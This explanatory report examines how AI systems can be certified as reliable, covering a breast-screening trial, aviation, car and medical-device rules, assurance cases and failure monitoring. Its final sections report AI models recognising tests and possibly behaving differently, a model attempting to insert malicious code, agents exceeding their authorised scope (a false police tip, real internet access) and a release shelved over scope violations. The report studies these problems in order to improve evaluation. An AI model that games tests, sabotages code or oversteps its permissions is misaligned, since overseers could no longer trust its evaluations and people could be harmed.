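The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for fewer readings. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate under standard screening, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening met the requirement because the upper limit was just below 1.20. The trial did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University reports "12 per cent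 fewer" without the confidence interval, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The higher sensitivity doesn't by itself show how many women benefited. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with the control group's 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78%, so most of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would probably have been found at the next screening, though finding a cancer earlier is often valuable, and others might never have harmed the patient.

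Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of reading errors, because some tumours are invisible at screening or develop afterwards. In earlier studies, only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Even excellent readers could therefore have prevented only some of the 93 in the standard group, which makes a difference between reading methods harder to detect.

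#### What accuracy could not have predicted

Before the trial, the researchers had to consider that using one reader instead of two for most women might lower detection from 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3, and they could have stopped the trial if it did. Detection instead rose to 6.4 per 1,000 over the whole trial. The result depended on the scores, the marks and how radiologists responded to both, so the model's accuracy alone would not have predicted it.

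Studies of past examinations can't measure how radiologists would change their reading once AI selects the images they see. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. It estimated that using AI to select examinations for human reading could cut the number of readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The estimate uses decisions that radiologists had already made without the AI, so it leaves out any such change.

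A trial of the whole process also compares it with what would otherwise happen. In MASAI, the alternative was double reading in which the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion. If second readers tended to defer to the first, independent double reading might have been harder to match.

The results don't support letting AI release patients on its own, because a radiologist read every examination. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Gommers says the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre, so radiologists elsewhere may respond differently to the same scores. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a much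 larger English programme, which is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

Lång and colleagues also counted readings and did not measure how long they took. Their estimate that the AI group saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work assumes 50 examinations an hour in both groups, but readers may spend longer on an examination when nobody else will check it.

Nobody can repeat a trial of this size for every update to the AI system, so the researchers plan to store the mammograms and run new versions on them, using the trial's outcomes as a reference. This will show whether a new version scores the old images better or worse, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

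## What certifiers require of AI today

Few AI systems go through a trial like MASAI before people rely on them. Regulators and certification bodies mostly work from evidence the developer supplies. Their approval may show that the developer followed an accepted process, that its documents are in order, or that somebody measured how often the system fails. The hospital needs a measured failure rate to know whether its model releases more than one urgent patient in 1,000 scans.

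| Field | What compliance mainly shows | Role of measured performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft equipment | A development process, stricter where a failure would do more harm | Part of the evidence |
| Cars | A documented argument that the vehicle is safe | Compared with a target that the manufacturer sets |
| Medical devices in the US | Reviewed test results, sometimes with a plan for later changes | Part of the evidence |
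| Tools for drug trials | Fitness for one stated use | The main evidence |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Technical documentation and quality management | The provider declares the accuracy |
| BSI's voluntary test of language model applications | Results on a set of tests | The purpose of the scheme |

### Why traceability fits learned models badly

Aviation regulators approve software largely based on how engineers developed it. Each item has an assurance level, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Higher levels require more checks. Engineers don't have to measure how often the software fails. At level A they couldn't, because the zero-failure bound requires 3 billion hours of testing.

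One of the main checks is traceability. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one. Suppose a conventional program has to warn the pilot when another aircraft comes within two miles. Engineers split this into smaller requirements, such as calculating the distance between two positions every second, until each is precise enough to implement in a few lines of code. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to its code and test, and any line of code back to its requirement. Engineers must justify or remove any line that no requirement explains.

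Now suppose a neural network has to detect the other aircraft in camera images. The overall requirement is just as clear, but nobody can split it into requirements for individual weights, because no single weight has a separate function.

A second check, structural coverage, also stops working for neural networks. Engineers record which parts of a program run during its tests, since a part that never runs points to a missing test or unneeded code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test image can therefore give 100% coverage, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from the coverage figure.

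Requirements for learned models also tend to be statistical. If a conventional program must warn of every aircraft within two miles, one missed aircraft proves that it is faulty. But a network that must detect 99% of them can miss one and still meet the requirement, so engineers have to estimate its detection rate from a sample. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists this among the gaps in its methods in *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a presentation on AI for air traffic management. It also advises that machine learning suits problems where wrong predictions have minor consequences.

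European guidance is meant to preserve some traceability by applying it to data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how developers should record every stage in producing each version of a model, from data collection to the final training run. These records help engineers find the cause of an error once they have noticed it. But the vendor whose model learned to read the scanner marker could have kept perfect records of all 1,000 scans and still missed the problem. The guidance also requires a check that the data are representative, which would have helped only if somebody had done it and noticed that nearly all the urgent cases came from one site.

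### Europe's rules and America's cases

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants general guidance in place before it approves many applications. Its central idea is learning assurance, planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on new inputs. Developers must test the model on independent data that reflect its intended use, and estimate how much worse it could perform on new cases. They must also freeze the model before it is used in flight. But EASA will at first reject learned components at levels A and B, and it accepts only models trained in advance on labelled examples.

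The amount of evidence required also depends on how much people rely on the output. EASA (2026) writes that a tool needs qualification if people use its output unchecked in safety-related work, but may not if somebody fully and independently verifies that output. The scan model would therefore need much less evidence as a second reader, although a doctor who sees its risk score first probably isn't checking it independently.

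These European requirements are still proposals. EASA published the first, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its replies in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA extended its draft guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with little or no human involvement. Until the rules are final, applicants agree on special conditions with EASA for each project.

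The FAA started from individual cases instead. Collins Aerospace wanted to replace a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. The company chose this function because it only advises the pilot, who can ignore a poor suggestion. That put it at level D. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA then agreed in writing what evidence would show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a valuable pathfinder. One of them works for Collins, but the agreement's modest scope supports their account.

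In a more demanding case, Daedalean was seeking level C approval from both agencies in June 2025 for a system that detects other aircraft visually, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025). The company had completed two of four audits and expected certification by the end of that year.

The FAA's statements on how far its existing methods apply are hard to reconcile. Its *Technical Discipline* says that assuring machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's 2024 roadmap tells applicants to use existing processes except where these are clearly inadequate. The Collins agreement suggests how the two fit together in practice, since it kept the existing approval process and added new kinds of evidence. General policy may take a while, as the FAA's list *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft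 Policy Open for Comment*, which leaves out advisory circulars, was empty on 28 September 2026.

#### The joint standard

Both agencies take part in writing a shared standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE calls ARP6983. The work began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why existing standards cannot be used reliably for AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

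The first edition will cover only levels C and D. Regulators tolerate a level C failure roughly once in 100,000 flight hours, so the zero-failure bound would require about 300,000 hours of testing, which is conceivable with simulation and recorded flights. The gap between this figure and 3 billion hours is a good reason to begin with the lower levels, though the committee may have had other reasons.

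Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a deeper concern about the standard, namely that it concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished model. The FAA has described six characteristics that it wants developers to turn into requirements and then demonstrate. Applied to the scan model, they might look like this:

| Characteristic | What it concerns | For the scan model |
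| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the development data | Agreement with the labels on the vendor's scans |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operating domain | What the model does with a child's scan |
| Expected error | The error in actual use, estimated statistically | Urgent patients released per 1,000 scans |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | A 95% confidence bound on that rate |
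| Sensitivity | How far a change in the input alters the output | Whether the answer changes if the patient moves slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Enough scans from both machines |

The third and fourth rows come close to the hospital's claim, although the applicant would still propose the numbers. The FAA seems right to want those numbers. A careful process makes errors less likely, but nobody knows by how much, so it can't replace a measurement. Process evidence is still useful for conditions the test sample may have missed. If the developers never collected images at night, a reviewer can see this from their records but not from a good result on daytime images.

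### Cars

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an opinion article by a safety engineer in Embedded Computing Design, argues that the standard suits AI badly for two reasons. The stronger reason is that a neural network does not fail in the ways a conventional algorithm does. It can overlook a pedestrian even when nothing in the car has broken. The other reason is that the standard assumes software always gives the same output for the same input. This can't be the whole difficulty, since a network usually does this too once its training has stopped.

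ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of failure under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses hazards from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, or that drivers misuse in a foreseeable way. Engineers list the situations they know to be hazardous, such as low sun that dazzles a camera, and improve the design or restrict its use. They also test the system in many other situations, on the road and in simulation, to find hazards they hadn't thought of.

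The manufacturer decides how much remaining risk is acceptable and how much testing would show that the car meets that target. For example, if it tolerates one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours, the zero-failure bound requires 30,000 hours of testing without one. A measured rate can therefore be part of the argument, but two manufacturers may choose different targets and both follow the standard.

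ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024, adds requirements for machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. Developers must define the conditions in which the AI component is safe and make sure the car stays within them while driving. They must also document the origin and quality of the training data, and provide evidence that the component behaves safely in a representative range of real conditions. The engineer's article describes this last requirement as a move away from deterministic proof towards observation.

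Most cars will need several of these standards at once, because a learned component usually passes its output to a conventional one. Suppose engineers designed the brakes assuming that the camera system recognises pedestrians at 60 metres. The evidence for the camera system must cover that distance in all the conditions where the brakes rely on the camera. If the evidence covers only 40 metres at night, each component may comply with its own standard while the car is unsafe.

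### Changes to medical devices

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA submission before they make a significant change to an authorised medical device. This is awkward for AI vendors, who often want to retrain a model when new data arrive. At the end of 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, the scan model's vendor might propose to retrain the model every year on recent scans, and to install a new version only if it releases no urgent patient in 2,995 fresh scans.

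Such a plan needs a limit on repeated attempts. A version just above the tolerated failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the vendor trains ten such versions and tests each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The FDA can look for this weakness when it reviews the plan, but for later versions it approves only the test procedure and pass marks, and it will not see each version's results before patients are exposed to it.

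### AIM-NASH

Regulators can qualify an AI system on measured performance if its use is narrow enough, as they did with the liver-biopsy tool AIM-NASH. It was the first AI tool the FDA qualified for drug development. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had approved it for use in clinical trials in March 2025, nine months before the FDA did. According to the EMA, the developers trained the tool on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials.

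Trials of drugs for the liver disease MASH have usually relied on three pathologists agreeing on a score for each biopsy. The EMA concluded that scores from the AI tool AIM-NASH, verified by a single pathologist, varied less than scores from the usual method.

Less variation in readers' judgments lets a trial detect a drug's effect with fewer patients. Suppose that 40% of patients on a new drug truly improve, compared with 20% on a placebo, and that readers misjudge one patient in five at random. The trial would then record improvement in 44% of the drug group and 32% of the placebo group, a difference of 12 points instead of 20. If readers misjudged only one patient in ten, the difference would be 16 points, and the trial would need about half as many patients to detect it.

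The same evidence would be much weaker support for using the tool to diagnose individual patients. A tool can be consistent and still score every biopsy a little too high. In a randomised trial this affects both groups, so much of the error cancels out when researchers compare them. Diagnosis involves no such comparison, so a high score could lead to a patient receiving the wrong treatment. The EMA's decision, like the FDA's, is therefore limited to clinical trials and leaves a pathologist responsible for the score.

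The EMA's decision also doesn't automatically cover later versions, because the agency qualified a fixed model and said that significant changes may require a new qualification. AIM-NASH is a useful precedent for the hospital because it has a stated use, a fixed version and a measured comparison with existing practice. The agencies' measurements of agreement and variation are less useful, because the hospital needs to know the rate of one serious error.

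### The EU's general rules

The EU's AI Act applies to many industries, so its requirements are broad. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance by adding backups.

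The article sets no maximum failure rate. A provider could declare that its scan reader is 97% accurate, but the rule that releases everybody would also be 97% accurate. Other parts of the Act, such as the duty to manage risks, should lead an assessor to ask about missed urgent findings, but the assessor would have to decide how many misses are acceptable.

For most of the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Some biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other features, need an outside assessor called a notified body. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the assessor reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. A provider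 that passes receives a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which is mainly about the documents.

None of this is compulsory yet. An amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would normally include a scan reader.

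### Certificates that companies can buy

Companies that want outside evidence sooner can pay for it. On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three schemes:

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk biometric systems | Documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data | For now, help in preparing for the EU assessment |
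| Language model applications | Performance on tests | An evaluation of results, strengths and weaknesses |
| Risk management for one product | How the developer identifies and controls risks | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

The biometric scheme is a pilot because BSI is not yet a notified body and can't issue the formal EU certificate. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited its competitor DEKRA for such assessments in March 2026, but DEKRA has not announced a designation as a notified body.

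Only the scheme for language model applications measures performance. BSI can test whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of abuse, and how well the application summarises texts. It tests the finished application, including the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards, which is much better than relying on published scores for the underlying model. How useful the result is depends on which questions are asked and how many. A chatbot that answers 95% of 500 questions correctly would probably get between 93% and 97% of similar questions right, but the score doesn't measure how many of the wrong answers could hurt somebody.

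According to Biometric Update, the Mark of Trust comes with the assessment of risk management. Neither the mark nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires anyone to have measured how often the product fails. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. Many of those leaders would presumably take a mark on a product as a sign that somebody had tested how well it works. A buyer should therefore ask for the performance evaluation and its test conditions.

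### Frontier models

The most capable general-purpose models are the hardest to qualify because they have no single intended use. Two Californian bills from 2025 focused on who should check AI systems. One version of SB 813 proposed letting the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and giving developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. The standards each body adopted would have largely determined what its certificates attested to. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. A register would help buyers avoid auditors with conflicts of interest, but it would not specify what an audit has to measure.

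For now, developers often decide whether to release a model based on their own tests. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is a reliability failure as Pan and colleagues define the term.

The decision is good evidence that a developer's tests can stop the release of a valuable product, but much weaker evidence about the models that pass. The developer chooses the tests, defines failure, sets the limit and judges the result, and it has a strong financial interest in releasing the model. A hospital that bought software to read scans on those terms would have to rely on the vendor's word for the failure rate.

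## How a reliability certificate could be built

The hospital doesn't have to take the vendor's word if it has a certificate detailed enough for somebody else to check. A certificate for the scan model could look like this, with invented figures:

| Line | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | Release adult outpatients, or refer their scans to a doctor |
| Failure and severity | Releasing a patient whose finding needs treatment within a day (severe) |
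| Operating envelope | The clinic's two current machines, patients without recent surgery, blur below a set limit, urgent findings in at most 4% of scans |
| Tolerated rate | 1 failure in 1,000 scans on each machine, with at most 40% of scans referred |
| Test evidence | 2,995 random scans from each machine, one per patient, without a failure (95% confidence for each machine) |
| Confidence rule | Release only if the model's stated risk is below 0.2% |
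| Referral rule | A doctor reads every other scan before seeing the model's score |
| Monitoring | Doctors reread 1,000 randomly chosen released scans a month |
| Events that end validity | A new version of the model or scanner software, a new guideline on urgent findings, an alarm from monitoring, or the passing of a year |
| Checked by | An auditor chosen and paid by the hospital, with radiologists who have no ties to the vendor |
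| Not covered | Urgent findings that doctors miss after referral, deliberately altered images, separate rates for small groups such as patients with implants |

The lines depend on one another. The test evidence applies only to the 0.2% cut-off, so if a manager raises the cut-off to 0.5% during a staff shortage, the system is no longer certified. If the clinic replaces one machine, it needs new evidence for that machine but can keep the evidence for the other.

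### The argument behind the certificate

An assurance case is the structured argument that connects these entries. Its top-level claim is about the failure rate. That claim depends on further claims that the sample was random, that the radiologists labelled it correctly, that the clinic runs the version the auditor tested, and that scans outside the envelope reach a doctor. Each of these needs its own evidence.

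A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that assurance cases often contain unstated assumptions, which lead to false confidence when people overlook them. For example, the clinic may move the scans of patients who go to intensive care to another archive. A random sample from the main archive would then leave out many of the most urgent cases, and nobody could tell this from the certificate.

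More testing doesn't remove doubt about whether the sample is flawed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the sample has a flaw that would let any model pass. A model just over the limit passes a sound test 5% of the time, so its overall chance of passing is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Using ten times as many scans would almost eliminate the chance of passing by luck, but the model would still have a 10% chance of passing because of the flaw. Reducing that chance requires finding out where the clinic keeps its scans.

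Doubts about different parts of an argument also add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use two rules from a method called Assurance 2.0. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidences in the parts. If they might not be independent, doubt about the whole is at most the sum of the doubts about the parts. The paper applies both rules to a small, seven-part piece of an argument that an AI model would not help cyber attackers. Having 95% confidence in that piece requires 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 50 parts, it would require about 99.9% in each.

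Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such figures for judgements about the future. They also point out that the calculation assumes every component is necessary, and that several different arguments for the same claim might work better. For instance, the hospital could check its archive against ambulance records and also collect a new sample as patients arrive, so that the case would fail only if both checks missed the problem.

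The percentages are often guesses. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to make an argument look rigorous. The figures are therefore more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether it passes.

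Assurance 2.0 also has a stricter rule that doesn't need percentages. If investigators can neither confirm nor dismiss a serious doubt about a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. This suits the hospital better, because excellent evidence about the scanners can't make up for an unanswered question about the archive. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording why somebody dismissed a doubt and what they assumed, so that reviewers can reopen it if circumstances change.

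### Analysing and correcting failures

Pan and colleagues propose starting with failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering exercise. For each way the system could fail, engineers list the causes, the signs that would reveal it and the controls that would limit the damage. They extend the analysis beyond the model to how it operates, how it uses its permissions, and how people and other systems work with it. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, all without an obvious failure in any single component.

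At the hospital, the analysis might show that nobody reads referred scans on Sundays. An urgent patient could then wait until Monday even if the model made no errors.

Once the model is in use, staff report each failure, look for its cause, correct it and check whether the correction worked. This check is difficult when failures are rare. Suppose doctors find four wrongly released patients in 5,000 rereadings before a repair and one in 5,000 after it. If the repair had done nothing, a split of the five failures at least this favourable would occur 19% of the time. The hospital should keep the repair if it makes sense medically, but can't yet claim an improvement.

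Pan and colleagues advise retesting after every change, but the hospital doesn't always have to repeat the whole test. A stricter blur check only sends more scans to doctors. It can't increase the number of urgent patients the model releases, so the hospital needs to recheck only the limit on referrals. Retraining can change the model's answer for any scan, so the hospital then needs to repeat the full test on both machines.

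Pan and colleagues also recommend writing the case before giving a system more autonomy, and starting with work that a person confirms. If doctors keep reading every scan for the first few months while the model runs alongside them, the hospital gets much of its labelled sample from work it would have done anyway.

### Detecting a rising failure rate

Suppose the clinic takes 100,000 scans a year and the model releases 60% of the patients, or 5,000 a month. Doctors reread 1,000 of those 5,000 scans. Normally, 0.5 in 1,000 released patients have an urgent finding. Then a change in the patients raises the rate to 2 in 1,000 released patients, or 1.2 per 1,000 of all scans, which is just over the limit.

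The hospital can decide when to raise an alarm by keeping a running total. Each month, it adds the number of misses and subtracts one, without letting the total fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches three. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It works better than raising an alarm at every miss, which would lead to several needless investigations a year, or waiting for four misses in one month, which would usually mean noticing the change far too late.

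| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice the rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any miss in a month | 2.5 months | 1.2 months |
| Three misses in a month | 5.8 years | 3.1 months |
| Four misses in a month | 48 years | 7 months |
| Running total of three | 14.5 years | 3.5 months |

The running total takes slightly longer than waiting for three misses in one month but gives far fewer false alarms, because it also uses the evidence from months with two misses. Pan and colleagues advise choosing a method according to how serious false alarms and delay would be. Here delay is serious, because at the new rate the model sends home ten urgent patients a month. About 35 will have gone home before a typical alarm, and rereading will have caught only about seven of them.

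The hospital can get faster warnings from signals that don't require a diagnosis. Pan and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the inputs, how often the system refers cases, and how often people overrule it. The hospital could also run the model every morning on a fixed set of old scans. If any score differs from the day before, something in the software has changed. These signals don't measure the failure rate, so a warning from one of them should lead doctors to reread more scans that week.

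Adding monitors also adds false alarms. Twelve independent monitors that each raised one every 14.5 years would together raise one about every 15 months.

### The Zurich scheme and the NIST draft

Researchers at Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company CertX have designed a much more detailed scheme. *A Certification Scheme for Artificial Intelligence based Systems* (Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 objectives for reliability and 156 ways to show compliance. For example, a developer must define and justify performance measures and work out how well the tests cover the intended conditions.

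They demonstrate two of the objectives on a model that finds vehicles on building sites. They simulate blur, fog, rain and dust, a practical way to explore the edges of an operating envelope. But they set the performance goal arbitrarily, at more than 90% average precision, where precision is the share of the model's detections that are right. The model met this goal on the validation images used during development, but on the test images its precision averaged 87% across the seven types of vehicle, and it found only 59% of the mobile cranes.

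Billeter and colleagues weren't trying to build a model for real use, so the shortfall doesn't count against their scheme. Their choice of precision as the goal is a bigger problem, because precision doesn't account for the cranes that the model misses, and a safety system on a building site would need a limit on those. Billeter and colleagues leave target ranges for performance under difficult conditions as a next step.

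*Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner and colleagues) applies the same scheme to a model that classifies skin lesions. With slight camera noise, the model's accuracy was 71% and its calibration error was 0.10. With stronger noise and a change in brightness, accuracy fell by only four points, but calibration error roughly doubled to 0.21. The hospital should run a similar test because its release rule relies on the model's risk estimates.

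The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes almost the opposite approach. Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for public comment until 6 October, is a method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals. Marks (2026) explains in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that the framework has no standard list of tests for every system to pass. Organisations first state what they need to know, then choose measurements, make them and question the results.

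The two approaches fit together fairly well. A hospital that followed the NIST method would begin with the urgent patients it must not release, and would probably not accept average precision as sufficient. It could then use the Zurich catalogue to choose tests for blur and noise. The hospital or a regulator would still have to decide what failure rate to tolerate.

### Certifying a general-purpose agent

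Suppose the hospital also wants an AI agent that does any office work the staff give it, with access to email, patient records and the web. Several lines of the certificate are now difficult or impossible to fill in:

| Line | Can the hospital fill it in? |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | No, since staff may ask for anything |
| Failure and severity | Partly: it can list forbidden actions but not every harmful one |
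| Operating envelope | Partly: it can limit the tools but not the requests |
| Tolerated rate | No, unless it separates spelling mistakes from leaked records |
| Test evidence | No, since past tasks may not resemble future ones |
| Confidence rule | No, for the same reason |
| Referral rule | Yes, for listed actions that need a person's approval |
| Monitoring | Partly: software can log every action, but people must judge the results |
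| Events that end validity | Yes, though new tools and stored memories may end it every week |
| Checked by | Yes |

*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a failure that no one had listed in advance. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to perform example tasks on random web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved killing and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a person near the scene. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't cover ordinary forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

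Collecting more stories like this would not produce a failure rate because, as Pan and colleagues point out, incident registries don't record how much the systems were used. They want field records that count tasks, hours or calls to other software, and list the version, tools and permissions in use at the time.

Brinsa proposes attaching approval to a documented combination of a model, its permitted actions and its controls. The hospital could, for example, limit the same agent to booking appointments. It would then have a year of past requests to sample from and a clear failure to count, such as cancelling the wrong appointment. Most of the certificate's empty lines could be filled in again. But each further job would need its own certificate, and 20 jobs with the scan model's limit would take 59,900 test tasks. Until that work was done, the agent would be approved only for the jobs already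 certified, not for general use.

### Training to the test and recognising it

One objection to any certificate is that developers will train their systems to pass the test. Marks reports that the NIST draft warns of this, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The danger is greatest when the test differs from the job. Training a model to detect urgent findings on this clinic's scans makes it better at its job, as long as the vendor never sees the test scans and the auditor draws new ones for each attempt.

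The definition of failure is harder to protect. If a missed finding counts as a failure only when it needs treatment within a day, the vendor has little reason to improve detection of tumours that need treatment within a month. The doctors who reread released scans should therefore record those missed tumours too.

More troublingly, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. An ordinary image classifier has little opportunity to do this if the hospital tests it on live scans in the usual software. Language models can pick up many more clues from their instructions and surroundings. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic describes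 the rate for a later model, Mythos 5, as significant, and adds that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected 29% of tests, testers would measure a violation rate of 0.71%, a fairly small underestimate. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that suspicion rose sharply in the scenarios that matter most, such as those about resisting a shutdown. If the model suspected 95% of those tests, testers would measure a rate of only 0.05%.

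Even experts with the same transcripts can't always tell how much a model's behavior depends on recognizing that it is being tested. Brinsa describes a test by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. When Anthropic replayed the situation, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for newer models. Anthropic doubted that awareness of the test explained the improvement. AISI thought this was unclear, because the newer models mentioned being tested far more often.

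A model that recognises a test could also behave worse in it than in real use. Anthropic reports four incidents in which Claude reached the real internet although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. According to Brinsa, Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, but later concluded that this explanation relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by asking a model whether it thinks the situation is real, and they may not know whether a test makes the model's behaviour look better or worse than it is in real use.

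The best available reply is to rely less on tests before release. The Institute for Security and Technology calls for gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This produces evidence from real tasks, but the first failures may affect real people. The approach is reasonable for an agent that needs approval before it cancels an appointment, but not for one with unrestricted access to patient records.

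### False assurance and stale evidence

A certificate may also make people less careful. Staff will remember that the model is certified and forget the line about patients with implants. Barrett and colleagues cite experts who fear that, without thorough outside review, safety cases could become a box-checking exercise. Marks suggests that managers ask what an evaluation left out as well as whether the system passed.

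Printing the exclusions on the certificate helps only those who read it, so the hospital could do better by building the conditions into the software. If the version number changes or the certificate expires, the model could no longer release patients and would refer every scan. It would then be much less dangerous for staff to forget the conditions. Without a certificate, they would probably rely on the 97% accuracy figure, which is more misleading than the certificate.

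Evidence can also go out of date faster than anyone can gather it. With 50,000 scans a year on each machine, the clinic needs about three weeks to collect a new test sample. If the vendor updated the model every month and switched off the old version at once, the clinic would have a certified model for about one week in four. The simplest solution is for the clinic to control the updates. It can run the new version in the background while the certified version stays in use, and switch only after the new one has passed. This requires a contract that stops the vendor from withdrawing the old version early.

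An agent is harder to keep up with because people have to judge its work. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per task, 2,995 tasks take about 750 hours, or 19 working weeks. If the provider changed its model every two months, a single reviewer could not finish testing one version before the next arrived. The hospital could hire more reviewers, or accept a weaker claim where mistakes do little harm. Testing against a limit of one failure in 100 takes only 299 tasks, or about two weeks' work.

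A contract can't delay changes in the patients or in medicine. After a change like the new treatment for small clots, doctors have to read the scans until somebody has retested the model.

### Who should check

Developers know their systems best and have full access to them, but they also want to sell them. Barrett and colleagues see some value in this bias if somebody else has the job of attacking the developers' argument, as a prosecutor answers a defence lawyer. They recommend challenges from within the team, from elsewhere in the company and from outsiders. In one case they cite, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. One person involved said the reviewers found this partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

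A state body has no product to sell, but it may lack the power to insist on access. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had done so with a frontier model. Anthropic has not explained why, and the decision may not have been entirely its own. But if a check depends on the developer's consent, a developer with something to hide can refuse it.

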